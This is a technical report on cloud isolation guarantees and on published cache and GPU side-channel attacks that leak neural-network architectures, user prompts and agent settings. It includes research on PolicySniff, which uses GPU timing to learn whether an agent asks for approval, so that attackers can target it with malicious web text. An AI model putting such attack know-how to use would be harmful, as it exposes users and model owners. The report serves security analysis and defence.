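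A customer can find out whether an instance shares its L3 cache, because Nitro reports the processor's real cache layout to the instance. An instance with *v* virtual CPUs has *v*/*t* cores, where *t* is the number of threads per core. If that number is a multiple of *C*, the number of cores that share each L3 cache, the instance can completely fill one or more L3 caches. Otherwise, at least one of its L3 caches has spare cores that AWS can rent to another customer.

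Take a machine with two processors, each with 24 cores and one L3, and two threads per core.

| Virtual CPUs | Cores | L3 caches filled | Can a neighbour share an L3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | A third of one | Yes |
| 48 | 24 | One | No |
| 72 | 36 | One and a half | Yes, the second |
| 96 | 48 | Two | No |

This agrees with AWS's rule of thumb that, on a typical Intel machine with two processors, an instance half the largest size doesn't share its L3 with other instances. (AWS writes that such an instance fills a "CPU core", but it must mean a whole processor.) Whether an instance shares its L3 depends on the chip as well as the instance's size. If only eight cores shared each L3, the 16-CPU instance in the first row would fill one exactly.

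A fairly large model can fit on an instance that shares its cache, because the 28 GB of weights in a 14-billion-weight model just fit in the memory of a c5.4xlarge. On the example machine, the model's owner would have to rent three times as many cores to get an unshared L3 cache, even if the model didn't need the extra cores.

The newest AWS machines have more cores, so a customer may need a larger instance to avoid sharing a cache. According to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026), the Graviton5 processor has 192 MB of L3 cache and 192 cores spread over four chiplets, which are smaller chips joined in one package. Each core runs one thread. To avoid sharing L3 with other customers, an instance needs all 192 cores if the whole processor shares one cache, or the 48 cores of one chiplet if each chiplet keeps a quarter of the cache for its own cores.

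An instance that takes up a whole L3 cache but not the whole host may still compete with neighbours for main memory. A Dedicated Host also removes that contention, because no other customer uses the machine. This is the simplest defence against a co-tenant attack, but the customer has to rent the whole machine.

Other clouds sell similar arrangements. Google calls its version sole-tenant nodes. Microsoft promises in *Virtual machine sizes that provide isolation in Azure* that a virtual machine of an isolated size will be the only one on its server. Microsoft withdraws these sizes when it retires the hardware they run on, so a customer who depends on one will eventually have to move.

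### Azure's protections and Marghera

Microsoft's *Isolation in the Azure* warns that someone sharing a physical server with a customer could be anyone, including someone malicious. Azure relies on what Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* calls logical isolation, in which customers' programs and data share hardware and access rules keep them apart.

Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* says that timing can leak small amounts of information even when access rules are perfect. Azure addresses leaks through the parts inside a core with a set of measures called HyperClear. The hypervisor prevents different customers' threads from running on the same core at the same time, clears the core's buffers, and limits how much memory each virtual processor can address. Microsoft also hardens its encryption libraries so that their timing does not reveal secrets, which protects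 keys but not a customer's own model-serving code.

As at AWS, the protection that Microsoft calls comprehensive applies only within a processor core. Beyond the core, Microsoft claims that Azure protects customers against "currently practical" side-channel attacks, a claim that does not cover attacks that become practical later. Microsoft is concerned about the use of cache directories to leak information between cores. It is also concerned about a new kind of prefetcher, a circuit that guesses which data a program will need next. The new kind makes guesses that depend on the data the program has already loaded.

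*Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* (Volos, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) presents Marghera, a system Microsoft researchers designed to extend isolation beyond the core. The researchers first worked out how the threads of one server processor, the AMD EPYC 7543P, share its caches, cache directories and memory banks. AMD had not published the functions that map addresses to locations in each of these, so the researchers recovered them by experiment.

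They used this information to write what they call an isolation contract for the chip. It lists groups of threads and memory pages that the hypervisor can give to different customers without overlap in the shared parts. The method applies page colouring to several structures at once. Where the hardware has its own partitioning feature, the hypervisor can use that instead.

Marghera only divides what customers would otherwise share. When a customer has a whole chiplet, for instance, Marghera doesn't divide the cache inside it, because that would only slow the customer down. Since the L3 is already private, memory colouring only has to separate structures outside the chiplet, so Marghera can use 2 MB pages, which don't work with ordinary page colouring of an L3.

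Microsoft reports that, in tests with a modified version of its hypervisor, isolation added less than 2% overhead when each chiplet had its own channel to main memory, and up to 4% when the system divided memory by colouring 2 MB pages instead. These figures don't include the capacity lost because each isolated customer must take a whole chiplet, even if they need only one core. This also means the machine can't hold more isolated customers than it has chiplets.

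The private memory channel is especially attractive for a model, because a neighbour on a separate channel should notice much less of the traffic from reading the weights. But a customer with one chiplet would then have only one channel's bandwidth, and the speed of reading weights from memory often limits the speed of decode.

Marghera is a research prototype that Microsoft presents as preparation in case newer attacks begin to threaten Azure customers. It eliminated every side channel that the researchers had identified on one model of processor, but others may remain. Microsoft calls the reverse engineering incomplete and says it will not scale to all the different machines in a cloud. The company is working with chip makers so that future processors come with the information that researchers now have to reverse engineer.

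### Noninterference

Proofs of isolation are usually based on a property called noninterference, which means that nothing one tenant does affects what another observes.

To state this exactly, let *s* and *t* be two possible states of the whole machine, and let view(*s*) be everything the observer can see of state *s*. The states may differ in any way that the observer cannot see, such as the weights in another customer's memory. Let step(*s*) be the state after the machine takes one step. Noninterference requires that, for every such pair,

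if view(*s*) = view(*t*), then view(step(*s*)) = view(step(*t*)).

If two machines with different secrets look the same to an observer, and no kind of step can make them look different, they will look the same after any number of steps. The observer therefore never learns which secret a machine holds.

The standard example, also used in Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, is a machine with one public register and one private register. A program that sets the public register to 1 whenever the private one holds 1 breaks the rule, because the observer can learn the secret from the result. A second program never touches the public register but does extra work when the private register holds 1.

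| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Private register | 0 | 1 |
| Public register at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Public register after the first program | 0 | 1 |
| Public register after the second program | 0 | 0 |
| Time the second program takes | 10 cycles | 500 cycles |

The second program satisfies noninterference if the view contains only the public register, but violates it if the view also contains a clock. A proof checker would accept both statements because they are theorems about different models of the same machine.

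Likewise, if the model of the toy cache machine contains only memory and registers, the victim's read of block 14 changes nothing the attacker can see, so the machine counts as isolated. But after that read, the attacker's probe of set 2 still takes 320 cycles instead of 80. A proof shows only what follows from its model of the machine, so the proof's value against side channels depends on whether that model includes caches and time.

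### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The Nitro Isolation Engine is the part of AWS's hypervisor that comes with a proof. AWS announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on every instance that uses Graviton5. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, an AWS vice president, calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.

A full hypervisor handles scheduling, device drivers and much else, which makes it very hard to verify. AWS therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into a small separate component, written in a restricted form of the programming language Rust. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that this component sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. The rest of the hypervisor can no longer access a customer's memory directly and must send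 a request, called a hypercall, which the component checks before acting.

The proof has about 330,000 lines of models and reasoning, up from 260,000 at the announcement. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks every step. According to the Amazon article *Isabelle/HOL*, an ordinary laptop could check the earlier version in half an hour.

The first part of the proof covers correct behaviour. For each verified hypercall, AWS wrote a contract stating what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. In an example from Amazon Science, a virtual CPU sends a request to be switched on. It must already be running to send the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and change nothing else. The proof shows that the code always finishes and meets its contract, which also rules out crashes and common memory errors such as buffer overflows.

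A second part covers confidentiality and integrity. It uses a simpler description of the system in which each hypercall is one indivisible step, and AWS proved that the detailed contracts agree with this description. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference with exceptions for a list of information flows, since a virtual machine must be able to reveal some things. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to accept those exceptions. Under the integrity theorem, an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other one unchanged.

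The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. According to Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), it covers the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, the power controls that a virtual machine can use, various utility calls, and some of the handling of failed memory accesses. Work on PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller is still to come. The PCI work matters for machine learning because a virtual machine normally accesses a GPU as a PCI device.

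The results also depend on assumptions, which Saidi says include that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS tests whether the real system behaves like the model, but tests cover only the cases someone tries. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and the proofs, but until then customers have to rely on AWS's description of what has been proved.

The proof rules out bugs in the verified code that would let one customer map another's pages or receive memory that hasn't been wiped. These are among the worst failures for a model's owner, because another customer could read the weights directly from memory, without inferring anything from timing.

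### Whether the AWS proof covers timing

Saidi, Amazon Science, Mulligan, and Becker and colleagues describe the theorems without saying whether the observer can measure time. Several details suggest that the model leaves time out, but none is conclusive.

Amazon Science describes each hypercall in the confidentiality proof as an atomic transition, which has a state before and after it but no duration unless the designers include a clock in the state. The proof also relies on a specification of the Graviton5 processor that covers the behavior chip makers guarantee for software. Such a specification normally defines the result of an instruction but not how long it takes.

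The Isolation Engine, the verified component of the hypervisor, enforces boundaries between virtual machines, but other code decides which cores they run on. That other code therefore determines whether two customers share an L3 cache.

AWS says it used formal methods to show that secrets have a negligible influence on timing in its encryption library, s2n-tls. It would probably publicize a similar result for a hypervisor at least as prominently.

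There is also a logical reason to doubt that the proof covers timing attacks. If two customers share an ordinary L3 cache, the observer can time its own memory reads, and the theorem makes no exception for timing, then Prime+Probe would be a counterexample and the theorem would be false. A proof that included time would need Graviton5 machines to divide the L3 between customers, or the theorem to list cache timing among the permitted flows. AWS's public summaries mention neither, and refer readers to a separate white paper for the scope and assumptions. A customer who wants protection from timing attacks would need to check there whether the model includes cache contents and elapsed time.

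Some of the publicity could be read more broadly. Wilson (2026) promises "No unauthorized information flow between VMs" in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*. InfoQ calls the isolation mathematically proven and recommends it to teams deciding where to run untrusted code. Unless the white paper states otherwise, it is safer to read these claims as covering only reads and writes of a customer's data, and to assume that another customer on the same machine can still learn something from a shared L3 cache.

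### A proof that counts cycles

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) proved timing isolation for a much smaller machine, a simple processor with several cores that they designed. Their proof, in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, shows that programs on the processor cannot learn about each other through timing, down to the individual clock cycle. They believe it is the first machine-checked proof of its kind for such a system.

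The specification describes an imaginary system rather than listing known side channels. In this system, each isolated program, or enclave, has its own computer, connected to the outside only by an agreed interface. The theorem establishes that the real processor, with its shared memory system, produces the same outputs in the same cycles as some set of separate computers. Separate computers share no cache or memory controller, so the theorem rules out every leak through shared hardware in the design, including kinds not yet discovered.

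The processor needs special hardware to make this true. Enclaves have their own regions of memory, and the cores take turns using the memory system in a fixed rotation, which divides its bandwidth by time. A core's turn comes at the same time whether the other cores are busy or idle, so a program can't learn about them from how long it waits for memory. When a core switches enclaves, it erases its caches and any other leftover state that could affect the next program's speed.

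Fixed turns would slow a large model considerably. Suppose a machine can read 200 GB of memory per second and serves a model with 28 GB of weights, all of which it must read for each token. With the machine to itself, the model needs at least 0.14 seconds per token. If two customers have equal fixed turns, it needs at least 0.28 seconds, even when the other customer is idle. The processor cannot reassign unused turns, because the other customer could then tell when the model was idle by noticing that its own reads had sped up.

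The theorem allows an attacker to find out that a particular enclave is running, because the processor refuses to start it a second time. The proof does not cover physical measurements such as power use, or secrets that a program leaks through its own behaviour. Lau and colleagues summarise the guarantee as meaning that an attacker on the same machine can learn only what a remote attacker could. For a model in the cloud, this would mean that a co-tenant could learn no more than a client, who can still send requests and time the replies.

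Lau and colleagues' processor runs small test programs and a toy password manager. They gave it just enough features to make the problem interesting and do not present it as typical of commercial chips. AWS's proof covers software that customers use every day but assumes that the hardware it runs on is correct. To extend a cycle-level guarantee to that software, someone would have to prove similar properties of a commercial server processor, and its maker would probably have to redesign the memory system first.

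## Laboratory attacks on models through the processor cache

Some AWS customers share an L3 cache, but not cores or memory pages, with other customers. What one customer can learn about another's model through the cache depends on how the model uses it. Since 2018, researchers have studied this by running neural networks on their own machines and monitoring the cache. The early attacks revealed the networks' architectures. From 2025, attacks on language models also revealed users' prompts and the models' responses, but none of the attacks since 2018 recovered the weights.

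### Layers as matrix multiplications

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own weight for each input, multiplies each input by that weight, and adds up the results. A layer with 10 inputs and 6 neurons therefore has a 10-by-6 matrix of weights. If the server handles 8 requests together, it stacks their inputs into an 8-by-10 matrix and multiplies that by the weight matrix to get an 8-by-6 matrix of results.

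A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides small filters across an image. Software usually turns this into a matrix multiplication too. Each filter becomes a row of one matrix, and each patch of the image becomes a column of the other. If the image has 2 channels (for example, two colours) and the filters are 3 wide and 3 high, each row has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 numbers. An attacker who learns the row length, and knows from the previous layer that there are 2 channels, can calculate the filter width as √(18/2) = 3.

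Large matrices do not fit in the cache, so mathematical libraries split them into tiles that do, copy each tile into a compact buffer, and multiply one pair of tiles at a time. The tile size in an open-source library such as OpenBLAS is public, so an attacker who counts the tiles can estimate the size of the matrix. The attacker can count them by watching the cache lines that hold the library's copying code, which the processor runs for each new tile.

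### Counting the tiles of a small layer

Suppose a library cuts every dimension into tiles of at most 4. A dimension of size *d* then needs ⌈*d*/4⌉ tiles (*d*/4, rounded up). For the layer with 10 inputs and 6 neurons, serving 8 requests at once, the attacker would count the following.

| Dimension | True size | Tiles | Sizes that give this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled together | 8 | 2 | 5 to 8 |
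| Inputs | 10 | 3 | 9 to 12 |
| Neurons | 6 | 2 | 5 to 8 |

The counts leave four possible numbers of inputs and four possible numbers of neurons, so 16 possible layers.

Timing can narrow this down. OpenBLAS avoids leaving one tiny tile at the end of a dimension by splitting what remains evenly between the last two tiles. A library that followed this rule would cut the 10 inputs into tiles of 4, 3 and 3. A tile of 3 takes about three quarters as long as a tile of 4. If the attacker counts *i* tiles, the full tile size is *P*, and the last tile takes a fraction *f* of the time of a full one, then

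*d* = (*i* − 2) × *P* + 2 × *f* × *P*,

which here gives (3 − 2) × 4 + 2 × ¾ × 4 = 10.

The method can't determine the number of neurons in this layer. The library splits the 6 neurons into two tiles of 3, so the attacker has no full tile to compare them with and still can't tell whether there are 5, 6, 7 or 8. Four candidates for one layer are easy to check, but ten such layers could leave 4¹⁰ combinations, just over a million.

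Attackers reduce the number of candidates by requiring each layer's outputs to fit the next layer's inputs and by assuming that designers prefer round numbers. If they assume an even number of neurons, only 6 and 8 remain. If they assume a power of two, only 8 remains, which is wrong. The candidate counts that researchers report depend on such assumptions as well as on the cache.

### DeepRecon and its decoys

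The first attacks on model architecture appeared in 2018. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepRecon, which identifies layers by the functions they call rather than by the sizes of their matrices. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, has separate functions for components such as convolutions, fully connected layers and pooling. Two programs on one computer normally share a single copy of the framework in memory, so one can use Flush+Reload to see when the other calls each function.

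Hong and colleagues ran the attack on a computer with a 4 MB last-level cache. The attacker watched a single use of the model and sent no requests to it. The attacker's average counts of eight kinds of operation were off by a total of 1.1 out of 62 operations for VGG-19 and 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet-50, two well-known image-recognition networks. A classifier trained on such counts picked the right network from a list of 13 about 90% of the time on average, and the right family more than 99% of the time.

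TensorFlow calls these functions on the CPU even when a GPU does the arithmetic, so Hong and colleagues expect DeepRecon to work against models that run on GPUs. Counting matrix tiles on the CPU would not work against those models. However, the basic version of DeepRecon doesn't reveal layer sizes.

The researchers also checked whether the weights could leak. They recorded which lines of code ran as they varied the weights and inputs, and found that the framework multiplied matrices the same way regardless of the values. They suspect that this limits every cache attack that monitors a network's instructions.

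The attacker may not need the cache to get most of the weights. Many companies start with a public model and train only its last few layers. An attacker who identifies the public model can download the weights of all the layers the company left unchanged. DeepRecon can also reveal how many layers those are if the attacker is watching while the company trains the model.

As a defence, Hong and colleagues ran a tiny decoy network that called the same functions at the same time as the real one. They also tried disguising the first three of ResNet-50's 16 blocks by adding harmless layers and splitting some of the paths between layers.

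| What ran | Average errors in the attacker's counts | Time for one use of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 2.9 | 17.9 seconds |
| With a decoy of one convolutional layer | 1,282 | 23.8 seconds |
| With the largest decoy | 2,211 | 26.3 seconds |
| With disguised blocks and no decoy | 29 | 24.0 seconds |

The decoys made the attacker's counts inaccurate, but they also made the model 33% to 47% slower. Hong and colleagues call this reasonable, but a company that serves a model all day would need roughly a third to a half more machines. A decoy also hides only the operations it performs. The one-layer decoy contained no ReLU activation functions, and the attacker still counted an average of 47 when the model had 49.

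These tests used the original attack. An attacker who knew about the decoy might learn its short, repetitive pattern and subtract it, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

### Cache Telepathy

In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) recovered the sizes of the layers, which DeepRecon mostly left out, by counting tiles as in the small example. They ran VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on a Dell workstation with an 8 MB last-level cache, using either OpenBLAS or Intel's closed-source library MKL. The attacker and victim ran on different cores under one operating system. The attacker monitored two of the library's copying functions, checking every 2,000 clock cycles, with Flush+Reload in one version of the attack and Prime+Probe in the other.

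Yan and colleagues inferred matrix sizes from a recording of how often two OpenBLAS functions ran. One function copied tiles of the first matrix, and the other copied strips of the second matrix, each up to 24 columns wide. The first function ran once, then the second ran 11 times, and then the first ran twice more. The first matrix therefore had three tiles in one direction. If the second matrix was narrow enough to fit in one pass, its 11 strips mean it was 241 to 264 columns wide. This width equals the number of filters, which the attack assumes is a multiple of 64, so it must be 256.

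For other layers, the attack gave only a range of sizes. In one layer of ResNet-50, the filter rows could have been anywhere from 68 to 384 long. The previous layer appeared to have 118 filters, so the row length had to be 118 times the square of the filter width. A width of 1 gives 118, which fits, but a width of 2 gives 472, which is too long, so the filters were 1 wide. However, the layer could also have taken its input from an earlier part of the network, which left a second candidate.

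Before the attack, each convolutional layer could have any of 32 filter counts and any of 11 filter widths, which gives 352 combinations. VGG-16 has five different kinds of convolutional layer, so there are 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, candidate models. ResNet-50 has many more candidates because its layers can also connect in different ways.

| What the attacker used | VGG-16 candidates | ResNet-50 candidates |
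|---|---|---|
| No cache attack | More than 5.4 × 10¹² | More than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Flush+Reload on OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe on OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload on MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe on MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The 2018 preprint started from more than 10³⁵ candidates for VGG but also ended with 16, so the size of the reduction depends more on how one counts the possibilities than on the attack. The number of candidates left matters more, because the attacker may have to train a network for each one. Yan and colleagues assume that each takes two days on a GPU at $3 an hour. Training the 16 candidates for VGG-16 would then cost about $2,300, and training the 512 for ResNet-50 about $74,000. For ResNet-50, training the candidates left by Flush+Reload on MKL would cost more than $884,000. Prime+Probe on MKL would leave far too many candidates to train.

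MKL was harder to attack because it handles small matrices with a simpler loop that Prime+Probe was too noisy to track. The choice of library has nothing to do with isolation, but it changed the result by a factor of about 10¹³.

Yan and colleagues considered changing the libraries to stop the leak. Multiplying without tiles would use the cache poorly and slow the model down too much. Using tiles less aggressively would only make some dimensions harder to recover. They suggest that smaller matrices would help because the attack can't measure a dimension of less than two tiles, but a network's large layers would still leak.

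### GANRED and compiled models

GANRED, which Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava published in 2020, doesn't require the attacker to share memory with the victim or study the victim's library. According to Liu, Yuan and colleagues in *DeepCache* (2024), GANRED builds its own network piece by piece and uses Prime+Probe to compare that network's cache activity with the victim's. When the two match, the attacker keeps the piece and moves on to the next.

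In *DeepCache*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues analyze how these earlier attacks work and argue that none of them works on a compiled model. A deep-learning compiler turns a network into a standalone program with its own multiplication code. The program doesn't call a common library, so there are no shared pages for Flush+Reload and no familiar functions for an attacker to study in advance. The compiler also adapts each layer's code to the rest of the model, so the same layer can leave different cache records in two models, and GANRED can't rely on a match.

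*DeepCache* shows that compiling a model opens another leak. The compiler chooses tile sizes and loop order to suit each layer, so each kind of layer uses the cache in a distinct pattern over time. The attack records this pattern with Prime+Probe. One neural network condenses the record into a short list of numbers, another finds where the pattern repeats, and the attack then looks up the most similar layer in a database built from 30 public image-recognition models, which together contain 372 layers and other operations.

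Liu, Yuan and colleagues attacked two models, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which they had kept out of the training data. They compiled each model with two compilers, TVM and Glow, and ran the attacks on an Intel desktop processor with a 12 MB last-level cache. The settings in the table include the number and width of the filters.

| Compiler and model | Layer types, through the L1 | Layer types, through the LLC | Settings, through the L1 | Settings, through the LLC |
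|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| TVM, VGG-16 | 88.2% | 100% | 89.5% | 100% |
| Glow, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 100% | 71.9% | 100% |
| Glow, VGG-16 | 81.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |

The LLC attack was at least as accurate as the L1 attack in seven of the eight comparisons, even though the L1 is faster and less noisy. Some of Glow's code used the L1 so inefficiently that it hid the pattern. A single loop loaded 1,024 cache lines into an L1 that holds 512, so every set looked busy all the time. The same loop did not fill the much larger LLC, where its pattern stayed visible. In a cloud, keeping customers off each other's cores prevents the L1 attack but not the LLC attack.

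*DeepCache* always returns a layer from its database, so its perfect scores require the database to contain layers with the same settings as the target's. Public image-recognition models resemble one another, but a company's private design might not resemble any of them. The attack also doesn't observe the connections between layers. Matching the sizes of inputs and outputs narrows the possible arrangements from more than ten million to 16 for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18.

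*DeepCache* and Cache Telepathy both recover a network's layer settings, and *DeepCache* also recovers how the compiler arranged the weights in memory. Neither paper reports the weights' values, although Mohammadi and colleagues write that both recover a network's parameters, a word that usually means its weights. Liu, Yuan and colleagues describe one remote attack, DeepSteal, that does infer weight values. It works on models with low-precision weights and exploits rowhammer, a fault in memory chips, so a partitioned cache would not stop it.

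### Reading a language model's text

In most layers, the pattern of memory reads is the same whatever the user writes. The first step of a language model is an exception, because it turns each token into numbers by reading that token's row in an embedding table. Anyone who can see which rows the model reads can tell which tokens it is processing. Table lookups in AES encryption have the same weakness.

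Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, exploited this on ordinary desktop computers. Programs for running language models usually let the operating system map the model file into memory. If another program opens the same file, both use the same physical pages, and the second program can use Flush+Reload to detect when rows of the table are read. The attacking program in this study has no special privileges and never sends the model a request.

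The reads come in two phases. During prefill, the model looks up all the prompt's tokens almost at once, so the attacker recovers them out of order. During decode, the model feeds each new token of the answer back into itself, so the tokens appear one at a time, in order and at regular intervals. This regularity helps the attacker remove errors. A hit between the expected times is probably noise, and a gap twice as long as usual probably means a missed token. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to repair the answer from these clues, and another to put the prompt's words in order using the answer.

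The researchers tested five models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, on five collections of prompts. They scored similarity by how many characters would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the recovered text into the original, with more changes giving a lower score. Recovered answers averaged 94.8% similarity and prompts 82.7%. Prompts of around 200 tokens scored only 32% to 35%, because the words in a longer prompt can be arranged in many more ways.

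Gao and colleagues emphasise a different score, for similarity of meaning, which averages 98.7% for answers and 98.0% for prompts. This score overstates how much the attack learns from the cache. In one test, guessing the prompt from the answer alone, with no cache record of the prompt, still scored 91.5%. Adding the cache record raised this to 96.9%. It improved the wording more, raising the character score from 55% to 76%. The cache is therefore especially useful for recovering names, numbers and other details that a reader couldn't guess from context.

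Gao and colleagues' attack worked on all ten programs they tested when the model ran entirely on the processor, and on nine when a GPU did most of the computation. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which reads the embedding table on the GPU, so those reads don't go through the processor's cache.

Recent Intel processors have a data-dependent prefetcher, the kind that concerns Microsoft, which also disrupted the attack. It loaded so many table rows into the cache that the standard method produced 5.6 million false hits a second. Gao and colleagues rewrote their program to avoid triggering the prefetcher, and the attack worked again.

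Two users of a single server who open the same model file are vulnerable to this attack. Customers of a cloud that gives each virtual machine its own memory pages are safe from it, even if they all run the same public model, because each has a separate copy of the file.

Prime+Probe might avoid the need for shared pages, but it detects activity in cache sets, not single lines. For example, a table with 32,768 rows, each holding 4,096 16-bit numbers, takes up 256 MB, or about 4.2 million cache lines. On the largest Skylake-SP processor, whose LLC has 57,344 sets, an average of 73 of those lines map to each set. Activity in one set could therefore point to dozens of different tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that a language model could choose among the candidates by looking for sensible sentences, but they left this to future work.

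*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) targets the step in which the software looks up each output token in a decode table to turn it back into text. Flush+Reload reveals when a lookup happens, and Prime+Probe records which parts of the cache it uses. The attack then groups similar records and uses a language model to reconstruct the answer. Putting the embedding table on the GPU would not prevent this, because the decode table is separate. The published attack still needs a shared memory page for Flush+Reload. *Spill the Beans* (2025) also used the processor's cache to leak tokens from language models.

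These attacks harm users more than the model's owner. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the attacker needs a readable copy of the model file and so already has the weights.

### GPU work in a shared cache

A processor's cache can also reveal what a GPU is doing if both are on the same chip. *SLAC* (2026) demonstrates this on Apple's M-series chips, where the processor and GPU share a system-level cache. Using Prime+Probe, a program on the processor fills sets of this cache and then detects when the GPU's work disturbs them. In earlier work on Intel chips, a program on the GPU monitored the processor instead. According to *SLAC*, no one had previously monitored individual sets of a shared cache from the processor to observe a GPU.

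Gao and colleagues note that a program can't use the processor's cache to probe the memory of a separate GPU. *SLAC* is therefore better evidence about laptops and other machines that combine the processor and GPU on one chip than about the separate GPUs that most cloud customers rent.

### Which defence stops which attack

The following table shows whether three kinds of isolation would stop each attack. The answers are deductions from what each attack needs, not test results.

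| Attack | What leaks | No shared memory pages | No shared last-level cache | Partitioned cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon | Types and order of layers | Stops it | May not stop it | Stops it only if the partition also blocks hits |
| Cache Telepathy with Flush+Reload | Sizes of layers and some connections | Stops it | May not stop it | Stops it only if the partition also blocks hits |
| Cache Telepathy with Prime+Probe | Sizes of layers and some connections | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
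| GANRED | Architecture | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| DeepCache, through the LLC | Types and settings of layers | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| I Know What You Said | Prompts and answers | Stops it | May not stop it | Stops it only if the partition also blocks hits |
| Detokenization Leaks | Answers | Stops the Flush+Reload half | Stops the Prime+Probe half | Stops the Prime+Probe half |
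| SLAC | Activity on the GPU | No effect | Stops it, if the processor and GPU share no cache | Stops it |

Separate last-level caches may not stop Flush+Reload. Gao and colleagues point out that processors in one machine exchange cached data, and a program that shares memory with the victim can detect this. This hardly matters between customers of the large clouds, since they don't share pages. The three architecture attacks that use Prime+Probe matter more there because the cloud's usual rules about cores and pages don't stop them.

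Researchers have tested few of these defences against the attacks. Hong and colleagues tested their decoys and disguised blocks. Gao and colleagues found that their attack failed when the embedding lookup ran on the GPU. They also found that, in one popular program, not sharing the model file made loading 17% slower, and serving several users with separate copies of the model took nearly 32% more memory.

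Yan and colleagues, Liu, Yuan and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues all recommend partitioning the cache, without testing it. Gao and colleagues say that Intel's partitioning feature, CAT, would stop Flush+Reload as well as Prime+Probe. That is wrong for programs that share pages, because CAT does not block cache hits across partitions. Yan and colleagues also list CEASER, a randomised cache, as a defence, but its designer later proposed CEASER-S to replace it.

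CAT's other gap, the shared cache directory, could matter for attacks that now use Prime+Probe. Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues built a covert channel through the directory that carried about 30 kilobits a second, or one bit every 100,000 cycles on a 3 GHz processor. In the OpenBLAS recording, each of the 11 strips took roughly 900,000 cycles. At the channel's speed, an attacker could take about nine readings per strip, which might be enough to count the strips. But the sender in that experiment deliberately transmitted data to the receiver, which a program running a neural network would not do. Running the Cache Telepathy attack on a server with CAT switched on would show whether the partition keeps a model's architecture secret.

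## Laboratory attacks on models between tenants of one GPU

Another tenant cannot probe a separate GPU's memory through the processor's cache, but it may be renting part of the same GPU. Data-centre GPUs are expensive, and a small model can leave much of one idle, so some providers divide a GPU among several customers. NVIDIA's products allow this in three main ways, and each leaves customers sharing different parts of the GPU.

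### Three ways to divide a GPU

By default, an NVIDIA GPU uses time slicing, in which a scheduler gives one program the compute units for a short time and then switches to the next. Each program has its own page table, so it cannot directly read another's data, but all the programs use the same caches.

NVIDIA's vGPU software extends this to virtual machines. Each virtual machine gets a fixed share of the GPU's memory and appears, from the inside, to have its own GPU. The virtual machines still take turns on the compute units, typically for a few milliseconds at a time.

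Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the hardware itself. It can split an H100, a newer data-centre GPU, into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own compute units, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels, and all the instances run at once. (AWS also calls its virtual machines instances, but the two are unrelated.)

| Part of the GPU | Time slicing | vGPU | MIG |
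|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | Programs take turns | Virtual machines take turns | Separate |
| Memory | Separate address spaces, no fixed shares | Fixed shares | Fixed shares, with separate controllers and channels |
| L2 cache | Shared | Shared | Separate slices |
| Last-level TLB | Shared | Shared | Shared on the A30 and A100 |

A provider can combine these methods, for example by letting two programs take turns within one MIG instance. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service also lets programs share a GPU, by running them as if they were one. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) warn in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that clouds must not use it for customers who distrust one another, because it does not separate their address spaces.

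### Time slicing and an agent's hidden instructions

Under time slicing, a program can detect when another tenant is busy by measuring how long its own work takes. *Leaky DNN* (2020) used the switches between programs to steal information about a neural network. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026) recovered a trained network's architecture with an F1 score of 94.40%. An F1 score combines the share of the attacker's identifications that are right with the share of true cases the attacker finds.

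Fu and colleagues used the same technique on an agent, a language model that can take actions such as deleting files or sending data. They used it to find out one setting, whether the agent's hidden instructions told it to ask for approval before a consequential action or to go ahead without asking. This would help someone who plans to mislead agents with malicious text on a web page, because some agents will act on the text without checking with a person.

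The setting affected the timing because the model was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer picks a few small sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. The hidden instruction influenced which experts the model picked for the rest of the text, and the serving software ran each expert as a separate job. In one set of tests, the same tasks took about 83 milliseconds less on average under the instruction to ask first.

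The attacker repeatedly ran and timed a tiny kernel. Stretches of slow readings showed when the victim was working. The attacker then compared each stretch with earlier recordings of the same task under each of the two instructions. In the main test, with 120 scenarios, the attacker identified the right instruction 94.17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.82% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under either instruction.

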